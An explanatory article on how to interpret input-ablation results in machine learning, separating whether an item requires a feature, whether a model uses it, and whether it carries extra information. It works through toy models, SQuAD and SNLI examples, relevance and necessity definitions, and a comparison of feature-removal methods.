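# Interpreting Ablation Results: What a Drop in Accuracy Shows About a Removed Input Feature

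## What an ablation test is and what people conclude from it

Ablation, in machine learning, is the removal of part of a system to find out what that part contributes. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, took the word from biology and used it in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Many ablation studies remove a component of the model, while an input ablation removes something from the model's input, such as the picture that accompanies a question, the question above a list of answer options, or the order of the words in a text. The tester then runs the test again and compares the two scores. Ablations of one kind or another are routine. According to *AblationBench* (2025), a benchmark for automated planning of such experiments, nearly half of the papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR from 2023 to 2025 received at least one review that mentioned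 ablations.

SQuAD v1.1 is a dataset of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages. One passage describes a grotto behind a basilica, a replica of the one at Lourdes "where the Virgin Mary reputedly appeared to Saint Bernadette Soubirous in 1858". A question about this passage asks to whom the Virgin Mary allegedly appeared in 1858 in Lourdes, and the correct answer is Saint Bernadette Soubirous. The passage, question and correct answer together make one *item*. A *feature* is any identifiable part or property of the input, such as the whole passage, the question, the date, the word order, or the function words (small grammatical words such as "to", "the" and "in"). An *ablation* removes, masks, shuffles or replaces a feature.

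Without its function words, the key clause becomes "Virgin Mary reputedly appeared Saint Bernadette Soubirous 1858", and most readers would still get the answer, the saint's name. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, went much further and replaced every word in this item with a tag that gave only its part of speech and a number. "Virgin Mary" became noun7 noun8, and the saint's name became noun27 noun28 noun29. They trained BERT-large, a language model from 2018, on text disguised in the same way, and it correctly answered "noun27 noun28 noun29". Matching the pattern is enough here, because the question and the passage share most of their tags in nearly the same order, and the answer comes just after the verb they have in common.

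*Accuracy* is the share of items that a model gets right, and the *accuracy drop* is accuracy on the full inputs minus accuracy after the ablation. The model gets a *surviving item* right both before and after the ablation, a *lost item* right only before, and a *gained item* right only after. The drop is the number of lost items minus the number of gained items, divided by the total number of items, so a fall from 80 right answers in 100 to 70 may come from 10 losses and no gains, or from 25 losses and 15 gains.

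### Three claims behind one number

An accuracy drop is a fact about one model, one set of items and one way of removing a feature. People use it to support three claims that reach further:

- The item requires the feature: no solver could work out the answer without it.
- This model uses the feature: its answer depends on the feature's value when the input is complete and normal.
- The feature carries information about the answer that the rest of the input lacks.

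People who build benchmarks usually want to show that their tasks require the input they provide. Dou, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CL-bench Life*, collected tasks about everyday material such as group chats, bank statements and fitness logs. When they removed the material and gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 only the final request, the share of tasks it solved fell from 19.3% to 1.7%. They concluded that the tasks "cannot be solved without the provided context". That is probably true of most of the tasks, but the test does not establish it. GPT-5.4 failed about four in five tasks even with the material, so its failure on those tasks without the material is no evidence that they require it. A few of the tasks it solved without the material apparently do not require it at all, since an answer must meet every point on a checklist, about 13 on average, and lucky successes should therefore be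 rare. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) makes the same inference. The accuracy of open models collapsed without the image, and the paper concludes that nobody can answer the questions from phrasing or memorised world knowledge alone.

The claim that a model uses a feature is about that particular model, and other items or other models do not bear on it directly. In *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026), a model learned from examples that came in two forms, or modalities, at once. Replacing the second modality with zeros cut accuracy from 0.967 to 0.336, and replacing the first cut it to 0.063, which the paper takes as "confirming that the model relies on both modalities". *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, argues similarly that the performance of 12 language models must come largely from the input rather than from memory, because their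 average accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.31 without the document. *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026) states the general rule behind both arguments, that if performance decreases when a feature is removed, "this indicates that the feature was important ...".

The insurance results show why one has to distinguish "in the model" from "in the data". Removing the driver's age from the text given to a language-model-based system slightly reduced its deviance (a prediction error, so lower is better), from 0.3229 to 0.3205. Removing the same field from a conventional statistical model slightly increased the deviance, from 0.3211 to 0.3223. Driver's age cannot both carry and lack extra information about claims in one dataset, so the opposite results reflect how well each system works with and without the field.

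Some medical prediction papers use ablation tests to draw conclusions about the information a feature carries. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is guessing. *Pharmacokinetic State Space Models for Unbiased Prediction of Haemodynamic Collapse* (2026) reports that leaving out drug history lowered AUROC from 0.7360 to 0.7069, and concludes that drug history carries "a significant learning signal". *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) concludes that its model's discrimination comes almost entirely from laboratory measurements, because removing age, sex or both changed the median AUROC by less than 0.01. On MIMIC-IV, a separate set of hospital records, removing both lowered it by 0.023. The paper's explanation is redundancy,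 meaning that the laboratory values in the original data could largely stand in for age and sex. The small change in the original data therefore did not show that age and sex were useless in another population.

Researchers who ablate a model's internal activations, rather than its input, draw the same two conclusions. According to *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), they take a large drop as evidence that the computation depends on the quantity they tried to remove, and a near-zero drop as evidence that it does not. Jiang found that the quantity was still present after the ablation in every case tested, so neither conclusion followed.

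### How the claims come apart

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give definitions that make the difference exact. Write $x_{-j}$ for the input without feature $j$. A model $f$ does not depend on the feature if some function $g$ of the remaining input gives the same output everywhere:

$$f(x) = g(x_{-j}) \quad \text{for all } x.$$

That definition mentions no data. The claim about information needs a distribution of inputs $X$ and answers $Y$. The feature adds nothing if

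$$I(X_j; Y \mid X_{-j}) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information. In words: once the rest of the input is known, the feature says nothing more about the answer.

Suppose two features are always equal, $X_1 = X_2$, and the answer is their common value. Neither feature carries any information beyond what the other provides. The model $f(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$ is always right on this data, yet it uses both features, since changing either one alone changes its output. For example, $f(0,0) = 0$ while $f(2,0) = 1$. The opposite can also happen, because a model that gives the same answer to every input uses no feature, even one that carries extra information.

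Comparing the best model with the feature to the best model without it also doesn't fully show whether the feature adds information. Raskutti and colleagues treat this comparison as a separate notion, based on prediction error, and its result depends on which models are allowed. Suppose the answer is $X_1^2$ and the input contains both $X_1$ and $X_2 = X_1^2$. The second feature adds no information because it can be computed from the first. But a linear model can't compute $X_1^2$ from $X_1$, so it will do worse when $X_2$ is removed.

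Requirement differs from both because it concerns a single item. Across a whole dataset, the dates in questions may well carry extra information, since some passages describe several similar events. But the Lourdes passage mentions only one apparition, so a reader can answer that question without the date.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) already drew the distinction between model and data for Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features. One variant was better for finding changes that alter the model's prediction. In a biological example with a sparse model, another variant recovered more of the features that truly mattered.

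### A rule for single items

Sugawara and colleagues state the problem for test items most clearly. They studied datasets rather than models, asking how many questions in a reading test a solver can get right without the skills the test is supposed to measure, such as following an argument or working out what a pronoun refers to. They listed 12 skills and paired each with an ablation meant to remove the features the skill needs. They then trained BERT-large on each of ten reading datasets and tested it on altered questions. In five of the datasets the solver picks the answer out of the passage, and the other five are multiple choice.

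Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the correct answer, $f$ the model and $s$ the ablation. The rule is:

$$\text{if } f(x) = y \text{ and } f(s(x)) = y, \text{ then } x \text{ is solvable without the skill.}$$

If a model $f$ still answers an item correctly after the ablation, that item is solvable without the removed features. Any model can show this, because one successful solver is enough. An item requires the features only if every possible solver fails without them, which a single model's failure cannot establish. When $f(x) = y$ but $f(s(x)) \neq y$, Sugawara and colleagues conclude only that $f$ cannot solve $x$ without the removed features; some other model might. They also draw no conclusion about items the model got wrong before the ablation, which is why the method needs a reasonably good model.

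The table shows the share of its original score that BERT-large kept under each ablation, averaged over the ten datasets. The score is F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, on datasets where the answer is taken from the passage, and accuracy on the rest.

| Skill | Ablation | Score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising question words other than interrogatives | Keep only words like "who" and "how" in the question | 53.2% |
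| Recognising content words | Keep only function words in the passage | 51.4% |
| Recognising function words | Keep only content words in the passage | 89.2% |
| Recognising vocabulary | Replace all words with part-of-speech tags | 47.4% |
| Attending to the whole passage | Keep only the sentences most similar to the question | 69.6% |
| Recognising word order | Shuffle all words in the passage | 61.6% |
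| Grasping how a sentence is composed | Shuffle words within each sentence | 78.5% |
| Understanding relations between sentences | Shuffle the order of sentences | 95.4% |
| Basic arithmetic | Replace numbers with random ones | 97.2% |
| Explicit logical reasoning | Drop words such as "not", "every" and "if" | 98.7% |
| Resolving pronouns | Drop personal and possessive pronouns | 99.1% |
| Reasoning about explicit causes | Drop words such as "because" and "therefore" | 99.6% |

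The results that drew the most attention were for content words only (89.2%), words shuffled within sentences (78.5%) and sentences in random order (95.4%). Sugawara and colleagues inferred that most of the questions BERT-large could already answer do not necessarily require grammatical or complex reasoning. Most of the scores were higher when the model was trained, as well as tested, on the ablated text.

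The bottom of the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because an ablation can't make an item unsolvable if it doesn't change that item. In SWAG, a dataset about what happens next in a video, only 8% of the items contained a number to replace. SWAG passages also have a single sentence, so shuffling the sentences didn't change them, yet they count in the 95.4%. Concluding that an item doesn't require a skill also assumes that the skill can't be used without the removed feature. The list of causal words had six entries, and a writer can describe a cause without any of them, so an item that is still solvable without those words may still require causal reasoning.

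These figures are out of date as measurements of what language models can do, but the experiment's design is less dated. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) ran a similar experiment on eight large language models and several older ones. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. With all nouns removed, every system that answered directly kept 36–72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI, a widely used benchmark, but only 14–29% on ANLI, whose questions people wrote to fool strong models. Size made little difference on MNLI, where the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the open model OLMo 3 kept 68% and 70%. The exception was Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers. It kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, though it was tested on only 400 items per task. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis concluded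 that when a model still performs well after an ablation on a familiar benchmark, the result is more informative about the benchmark than about the model, which is how the 2019 rule was meant to work.

Someone who has to run an ablation test, or judge one, can proceed in this order:

1. State which claim is at stake: that the item requires the feature, that the model uses it, or that it carries extra information.
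2. Remove the feature without otherwise damaging the input. A model may fail simply because the altered input looks like nothing in its training data.
3. Compare the two runs item by item, and take out chance and noise.
4. Test whether a solver can reconstruct the feature from the rest of the input or from what it already knows.
5. Decide whether each item needs the feature, which together with step 4 sorts the items into four cases.
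6. Test whether the model uses the feature, by changing it to another valid value and checking that the answer changes as it should.

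## Why a drop does not prove use and survival does not prove disuse

This example again uses two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that both always equal the correct answer, which is 1 on half the items and 0 on the rest. Models A, B and C below all score 100% on the full input, but ablating $x_1$ gives a misleading result for each of them.

Model A answers with the value of $x_2$ but abstains if $x_1$ is missing. Abstentions count as wrong, so deleting $x_1$ lowers the model's accuracy from 100% to 0%. But changing $x_1$ between 0 and 1 never changes the answer. Although the drop is the largest possible, it supports none of the usual claims. The model does not use the value of $x_1$, no item requires $x_1$, and $x_1$ carries no information that $x_2$ lacks.

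Model B answers 1 only if both features are 1. If a tester sets $x_1$ to 0 everywhere, B answers 0 to every item and gets half of them right. B does use $x_1$, because changing $x_1$ to 0 on an item where both features are 1 changes the answer. But $x_2$ alone is enough to answer every item correctly, so a drop does not prove that the items require the removed feature or that it carries extra information. The size of the drop also depends on what replaces $x_1$. B still scores 100% if $x_1$ is set to 1 everywhere, and 75% if a coin flip replaces it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) likewise argues that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for components inside a network.

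Model C answers with $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Suppose the tester removes $x_1$ from the data and trains a new model. The new model learns to use $x_2$ and scores 100%, so accuracy does not drop. This result correctly shows that $x_1$ adds nothing to $x_2$ in this data, but it does not show that the original model ignores $x_1$, since C uses only that feature.

| Model | Ablation of $x_1$ | Accuracy | Does the model use $x_1$? | Does any item require $x_1$? | Does $x_1$ add information? |
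|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Delete it | 100% → 0% | No | No | No |
| B | Set it to zero | 100% → 50% | Yes | No | No |
| C | Delete it and retrain | 100% → 100% | Yes | No | No |

The last two columns never vary because they describe the items and the data, which are the same for all three models.

### Other explanations of a drop

A drop in accuracy has at least five possible causes besides the model's use of the feature:

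- Input damage: the altered input is unlike the training data, and the model does badly for that reason, whatever information the tester removed.
- Removal of more than the tester intended: deleting a photograph, for example, also deletes any text printed in it.
- A changed default response: the model treats a missing feature as a reason to abstain, refuse or give some fixed answer, as Model A does.
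- A different model: if the tester retrains after the ablation, the two scores belong to two models.
- Chance: a model that samples its answers can lose a few items between two runs on identical input.

It is easy to remove too much by accident, even with numbers in a table. A common ablation shuffles one feature among the items, so that each item gets a real value from some other item. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where this goes wrong. The label and $x_1$ are independent random numbers with variance 1, $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$, and the model predicts $x_1 - x_2$. On the real data the prediction is always 0 and the average squared error is 1. Shuffling $x_1$ raises the error to 3, even though $x_1$ contains no information about the label. The error rises because the prediction stayed at 0 only while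 $x_1$ and $x_2$ matched, and the shuffle broke that match.

Changed default responses may become more common as developers train models to decline when an input is missing. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions shown with the proper image and to decline when the image was blank or was one of two kinds of wrong image. Before this training, the models answered 45–88% of the questions with blank or wrong images as if they had seen proper evidence. Afterwards the figure was 3–18%, and the problem disappeared for blank images. Declining is useful in a deployed system, but it makes a blank-image ablation misleading, because the trained model would score close to zero even on questions whose wording gives the answer away. Such questions were common, since at least one of five models answered 46% of the questions correctly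 without the image.

Statisticians call the comparison with a retrained model "leave one covariate out". *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) gives the definition:

$$\hat\psi_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(\hat m_{-j}(x_i^{-j}),\,y_i\big)-\ell\big(\hat m(x_i),\,y_i\big)\Big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the error on one item, $\hat m$ is the model trained on all the features, and $\hat m_{-j}$ is a separate model trained without feature $j$. As *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) explains, a correlated feature can account for part of the missing feature's signal in the new model. In Model C's case, the correlated feature accounts for all of that signal.

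The score after retraining also depends on the learning algorithm. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, built a dataset in which four features determine the answer exactly, a fifth is random, and a sixth matches the answer 75% of the time. Standard decision-tree algorithms selected the sixth feature and produced worse trees than they would have without it. A procedure that discards unhelpful features one at a time cut the error from 18.8% to 0%. Removing features improved the score, so a change in score after retraining need not reflect how much information the removed feature carried.

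### How a model can use a feature and still survive its removal

Ablation can fail to reveal that a model uses a feature even when the model isn't retrained. If Model B instead answered 1 whenever *either* feature was 1, setting $x_1$ to zero would not lower its accuracy, because the other feature would still be 1 on every item with the answer 1. But the model would be using $x_1$, because changing $x_1$ to 1 when both features are 0 would change its answer to 1.

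Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with a standard example. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it. The bottle still breaks if only one throw is removed, so removing one cause at a time would make it seem that neither throw mattered. Mueller recommends also adding the cause where it was absent. This works in the "either" model, where setting $x_1$ to 1 everywhere makes the model answer 1 to every item and lowers accuracy to 50%.

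A backup feature can also hide use. Suppose a model answers from $x_1$ and uses $x_2$ only if $x_1$ is missing. This is the reverse of Model A, because deleting $x_1$ does not lower accuracy even though $x_1$ decides every answer on complete inputs. In the philosophers' version, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would have hit a moment later.

Mueller was writing about components inside neural networks, where researchers had already found such backups. Nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and Mueller thought the effects of several components usually add up, so removing any one has some effect. I would not assume the same of test inputs, where redundancy can be complete, as when a caption states what the picture shows.

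*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) examines models that use heart ultrasound to estimate what fraction of its blood a ventricle pumps out with each beat. The ablation replaces the ventricle in the image with a patch of similar brightness but no structure. If the prediction stays the same, the paper concludes only that the replacement did not change it. The model might be getting equivalent information from the surrounding muscle. It might also be relying on the position of the dark region, which the patch leaves in place, in which case the ablation has not removed the part of the feature that the model uses.

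Jiang illustrates incomplete removal inside a network with a two-number example. The network stores the answer $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the tester deletes the first copy. Accuracy collapses if later layers read the first copy and stays the same if they read the second, although the network still contains $y$ in both cases. One of Jiang's real networks had to track whether a string of digits contained an odd or even number of ones. Deleting the single direction in its activations that a simple classifier had picked out lowered its accuracy by 0.02%. The network lost almost all its accuracy when Jiang kept deleting directions until no linear classifier could recover whether the number of ones was odd or even.

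### Why information belongs to the data

The mutual information behind the claim about extra information can be measured in bits. Write $Q$ for the question, $V$ for the image and $A$ for the correct answer. The entropy $H(A \mid Q)$ is the average uncertainty about the answer, in bits, for someone who knows the question. $H(A \mid Q, V)$ is the uncertainty that remains once that person has also seen the image. The *conditional mutual information*, which is what the image adds to the question, is the difference:

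$$I(A;V\mid Q) = H(A\mid Q) - H(A\mid Q,V).$$

Suppose a question asks whether a traffic light is red or green, and the two are equally common. The question leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, which the image removes, so the image adds 1 bit. Now suppose the question asks for the colour of a banana, which is yellow in 90% of the pictures and green in the rest. The question leaves only 0.47 bits, so the image can add at most that much. In the data for Models A, B and C, $x_2$ leaves no uncertainty, so $x_1$ adds 0 bits.

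No model appears in the formula. Both entropies depend only on how often questions, images and answers occur together, and they would be the same if nobody had ever trained a model on the data. Ahmed and colleagues therefore define a separate quantity for a model with parameters $\theta$, which they call its grounding:

$$G(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid Q,V)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid Q,V')\big)\Big].$$

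$V'$ is another image drawn at random from those that go with the same question, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's answer probabilities move when one image replaces the other. On the traffic-light questions, the image carries 1 bit regardless of the model, but a model that always outputs "red" has a grounding of zero.

Ahmed and colleagues prove that the best model that ignores the image has an expected training loss exactly $I(A;V\mid Q)$ higher than that of the best model overall. So when the image adds little information, ignoring it barely raises the training loss.

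Grounding can also miss a model's use of a feature. If $x_2$ is the question and $x_1$ is the image, each value of $x_2$ occurs with only one value of $x_1$, so $V'$ always equals $V$ and the grounding is zero, even for Model C, which uses only $x_1$. To show that C depends on $x_1$, we would need an input on which the two features disagree, and the data contain none.

### Relevance and necessity

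Researchers working on feature selection, which means choosing the inputs to train a model on, had to deal with redundancy decades ago. John and colleagues proposed two degrees of relevance. Let $S_i$ stand for all the features other than $X_i$. The feature $X_i$ is *strongly relevant* if, for some values that can occur together,

$$p(Y=y\mid X_i=x_i,\,S_i=s_i)\;\neq\; p(Y=y\mid S_i=s_i).$$

A feature is *strongly relevant* if knowing it can change the probability of an answer even when every other feature in the input is known. Equivalently, its conditional mutual information with the answer, given the others, is above zero. A feature is *weakly relevant* if it is not strongly relevant but can change the probability of an answer when only some of the other features are known. All remaining features are *irrelevant*.

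Their example has five binary features. $X_4$ is always the opposite of $X_2$, $X_5$ is always the opposite of $X_3$, and the answer is 1 when exactly one of $X_1$ and $X_2$ is 1. $X_1$ is strongly relevant because nothing can replace it. $X_2$ and $X_4$ are weakly relevant because either can replace the other, and $X_3$ and $X_5$ are irrelevant. By the same definitions, both features in the data for Models A, B and C are weakly relevant. Either one can be removed without losing any information about the answer, but removing both leaves none.

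Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, restated the idea in terms of an ideal classifier that knows all the true probabilities and always picks the most likely answer. A feature is strongly relevant if removing it makes this classifier perform worse. If "worse" means less accurate, the two definitions don't quite match. Suppose half the banana pictures raise the probability of "yellow" from 90% to 100%, and the other half lower it to 80%. The pictures carry information, but the best guess is "yellow" in every case, so removing them doesn't reduce accuracy. Ewald and colleagues prove a similar result for squared error, using a feature that affects only the spread of the labels around their average. A score can therefore stay the same after an ablation even though the removed feature carries extra information and the model is the best possible by that score.

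Relevance doesn't determine what a particular model will use, either. Kohavi and John take three random binary features and let the answer be 1 if $X_3$ is 1 or if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both 1. All three are strongly relevant. But if the learner can only use rules of the form "all of these conditions hold", its best rule is $X_3$ alone, which is right 87.5% of the time, so the model ignores two strongly relevant features. They also describe the opposite case, a feature that always equals 1. It carries no information, but a linear classifier whose cut-off is fixed at zero may need it to shift its decision boundary, so removing it can lower accuracy.

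Work on formal explanations of classifiers defines necessity logically, for one prediction by one model. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition on sufficient sets of features. A set is sufficient if holding its features' values fixed keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is *necessary* for the prediction if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set.

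One of their classifiers has four binary features and outputs 1 when at least two of the first three are 1. If all four features are 1, the minimal sufficient sets are $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$. No feature appears in all of them, so none is necessary, even though the classifier uses the first three.

Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, found a simpler test. A feature is necessary for a prediction exactly when changing that feature alone can change the prediction. If every minimal sufficient set contains the feature, then the other features together are not sufficient, so with them held fixed, some value of this feature must produce a different output. The converse follows by the same reasoning in reverse. They call a feature *useful* if it is necessary for at least one input.

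This kind of necessity is about a model's use of a feature to produce its output, right or wrong, not about whether another solver could manage without the feature. By this definition, $x_1$ is necessary for every answer that Model C gives. For Model B, $x_1$ is necessary when both features are 1, but not when both are 0, because either zero alone determines the answer.

Whether $x_1$ is necessary in Model A depends on which values it can take. If it can only be 0 or 1, it is never necessary, but if it can also be "missing", it is necessary for every answer. A tester who edits $x_1$ allows only 0 and 1, while a tester who deletes it also allows "missing", so they would reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

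### What one success proves and many failures do not

Under the rule from Sugawara and colleagues, one success shows that an item is solvable without a feature. No number of failures shows that it is unsolvable without the feature, because a solver that nobody has built yet might succeed. When $x_1$ is removed, Model A fails on every item, and so would a thousand copies of it, but a program that outputs $x_2$ solves them all.

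The success must be genuine. Random guessing solves about a quarter of the items on a four-option test, and anyone who knows the answer to an item can write a program that always prints it. So the solver must beat guessing over many items without having had access to the answers. Even then, some of its successes will be due to luck.

Proof that items require a feature has to come from an argument about the inputs, not from the failure of many models. If two items are identical after the ablation but have different correct answers, no solver that sees only the remaining input can reliably get both right.

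Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, used this kind of construction to show that a failed test may reveal little about a dataset's quality. A partial-input test keeps only one part of the input, and their version trains a new model on that part. They worked with SNLI, where the task, as in MNLI, is to label how a second sentence (the hypothesis) relates to the first (the premise). If a model can find the label from the hypothesis alone, the dataset contains a shortcut. When a hypothesis-only model failed, researchers often concluded that the items were hard or the dataset was well made.

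Feng and colleagues first made three copies of every item, one for each label, and replaced the premise in each copy with that copy's label. A model given the full input can read the label from the premise, but a model given only the hypothesis gets three identical inputs with three different labels, so its accuracy can't exceed one in three.

A premise-only test would catch that shortcut, so they next split the shortcut between the two sentences, with one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. When the premise contains code word A, B in the hypothesis means that the hypothesis follows from the premise, F means that it contradicts the premise, and D means neither. With the other premise code words, the same three hypothesis words indicate different labels. In the version that contains only the nine pairs of code words, each word occurs equally often with all three labels.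 Either word alone therefore gives 0 bits of information about the label, but once one word is known, the other gives $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, which is enough to determine the label. Both partial-input tests miss this shortcut, even though a lookup table with nine entries solves the whole dataset.

The failures correctly indicate that these items require both parts of the input, as the construction proves. But they do not show that solving the items takes any understanding of the sentences, because an item can require the premise without requiring the skill that the premise was supposed to test.

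A milder version of the same thing occurred in real data. A classifier based on BERT scored 88.28% on SNLI with the full input and 70.10% with only the hypothesis. When Feng and colleagues added the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis, the score rose to 74.6%. With that noun, the model solved about 15% of the items that had looked "hard" because the hypothesis-only model failed on them. In one, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". The model correctly predicted a contradiction, though no person would see one between the hypothesis and that noun alone, because in similar training items children smile at cameras and a hypothesis about crying contradicts the premise.

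SWAG had gone further and chosen wrong answers specifically to fool a group of classifiers, including partial-input ones. BERT, a much stronger model given the full input, still solved the dataset easily. Feng and colleagues took this as a sign that filtering against weak solvers may produce items just hard enough to beat those solvers.

A successful partial-input test proves that the data contain a usable cue. But as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out, it doesn't show that models use the cue. A model that sees the full input may have learned something better. A more direct check, discussed in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), is to edit part of the full input and see whether the model's answer changes.

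## Removing the feature without damaging the input

Most models cannot run on an input with a missing feature. If a classifier takes ten numbers, a tester who removes one must either put something in its place or train another model. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) catalogues 26 methods that measure a feature's influence by removing it, and identifies 14 different ways they remove it.

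They also define complete removal. Let $S$ be the set of features that stay, $x_S$ their values, and $F(x,S)$ the model's output after the removal. Then

$$F(x,S)=F(x',S)\quad\text{whenever}\quad x_S=x'_S.$$

Removing a feature must produce the same output for any two inputs that differ only in that feature. Blurring part of a photograph fails this condition because a large shape, such as a mountain, remains visible. One version of LIME, a popular explanation method, also fails it because it replaces a category with a random different category. If the feature can only be yes or no, the replacement is always the opposite of the original, so the original value can still be inferred.

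Even a complete removal can damage the input by leaving the model with something unlike its training data. The common methods differ in what they remove and in what else they disturb:

| Method | What it removes | What else it disturbs | What it can show about use or extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The value and its place in the input | Length, grammar, the position of everything that follows | Little, since a drop may be a response to the gap |
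| Mask token | The value, but not its place | Little if the model met the token in training; otherwise the response is arbitrary | Little, for the same reason |
| Zero or mean | The value | May create a value that no real item has, or one with a meaning of its own | Use, if the replacement is a valid value |
| Draw from the overall distribution | The link to the answer and to the other features | Creates combinations that never occur | Use, though perhaps only on unrealistic inputs |
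| Draw conditional on the other features | Only what the other features cannot predict | Little, if the tester knows the conditional distribution | A drop shows both use and extra information |
| Shuffling the parts of one item | Their order | Grammar and neighbouring words | Use of the order, if the shuffled input is still normal |
| Retraining without the feature | The feature, in training and in testing | Everything the original model had learned | Extra information, as far as the new model can exploit it |

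All seven methods give the same kind of evidence about whether an item requires the feature, so the table omits that claim. If a model still answers an item correctly after the removal, and not by luck, the item can be solved without whatever the method actually removed.

### Random replacement values

The usual way to draw from a feature's overall distribution is to shuffle its values among the items. This can produce absurd combinations, such as a six-year-old with a driving licence, and the mismatch alone can raise the error, as in the earlier example from Ewald and colleagues. A conditional draw avoids this by choosing a value that fits the rest of the item, which for the six-year-old would nearly always be "no licence".

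A drop in accuracy after a conditional draw is unusually strong evidence, because a real drop shows both that the model uses the feature and that the feature carries information about the answer that the other features don't. A model that ignored the feature would give the same answers as before. If the feature added no information once the other features were known, the drawn value would relate to the other features and to the answer exactly as the original value did, so the model's expected accuracy would not change.

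The absence of a drop shows much less. If two features are copies of each other, the draw always returns the original value, so it can't reveal which one the model uses. The grounding measure described earlier has the same limitation. The effect is milder when the features are strongly correlated but not identical. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* points out that the conditional distribution is then much narrower than the overall one, so the new value stays close to the old.

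The tester also has to estimate the conditional distribution. *xplainfi*, a software package for such tests (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), offers four ways to do this. The simplest assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution, which is fast but rules out categorical features. The estimate may be good enough for a table with a dozen columns, but a paragraph or a photograph requires a generative model, whose errors become part of the ablation.

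*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues against conditional draws when the question is about the model, because an experimenter can set one of a model's inputs by hand without affecting the others. The paper warns against "improving" SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, by replacing overall draws with better approximations of conditional ones. This is right about the model as a mathematical function. Model C from the previous section, which reads one of two identical features, would fail after an overall draw and pass after a conditional one. But most testers care about how a model handles normal inputs, and an overall draw may show only how it handles unrealistic ones, such as six-year-old drivers.

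### Unfamiliar inputs

Most of a drop in accuracy can come from the model's unfamiliarity with the altered input. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every image with the average colour, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained new ResNet-50 models from scratch on images altered in the same way, and those models reached 63.53%. So at least 63 of the 76 points were lost because the original model could not use information that was still in the images.

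Hooker and colleagues call the procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They designed it to test methods that rank pixels by importance. Accuracy should fall more under a better ranking when the top-ranked pixels are missing from both the training and the test images.

They also tried it on artificial data with 16 features, of which only the first four depended on the quantity to be predicted. When they removed the 12 irrelevant features first, a model fitted to the full data quickly got worse, while retrained models did not get worse until informative features were removed too. This happened because all 16 features contained the same random noise, so the fitted model could use the irrelevant features to cancel the noise in the informative ones. Its old weights no longer cancelled the noise once the irrelevant features were gone, but retraining could produce weights that did so with the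 four informative features alone.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) agree that unfamiliar inputs are a problem but dispute the reason. They argue that the cause of a drop is unambiguous for a particular trained model, because the tester replaced the features and the output changed. A model trained on such altered inputs would be a different model. They object instead that training never determined the original model's response to these inputs.

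Suppose someone trains a classifier to label single words as positive or negative, then tests it by replacing each word with a mask token. Every ablated input is now the same mask, which never occurred in training. The classifier's label for this input depends largely on the random starting weights and on settings the developer chose for other reasons, so the ablation reveals little about what the model learned from data.

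Hase and colleagues then compared five ways of removing words:

- *Attention mask*: the words stay in the input, but the model's attention mechanism cannot reach them.
- *Mask token*: a special token takes the place of each word.
- *Slice out*: the words disappear and the text closes up.
- *Zero vector*: zeros replace the list of numbers that represents each word inside the model.
- *Marginalise*: a language model proposes words for the gaps, and the tester averages the classifier's predictions over the proposals.

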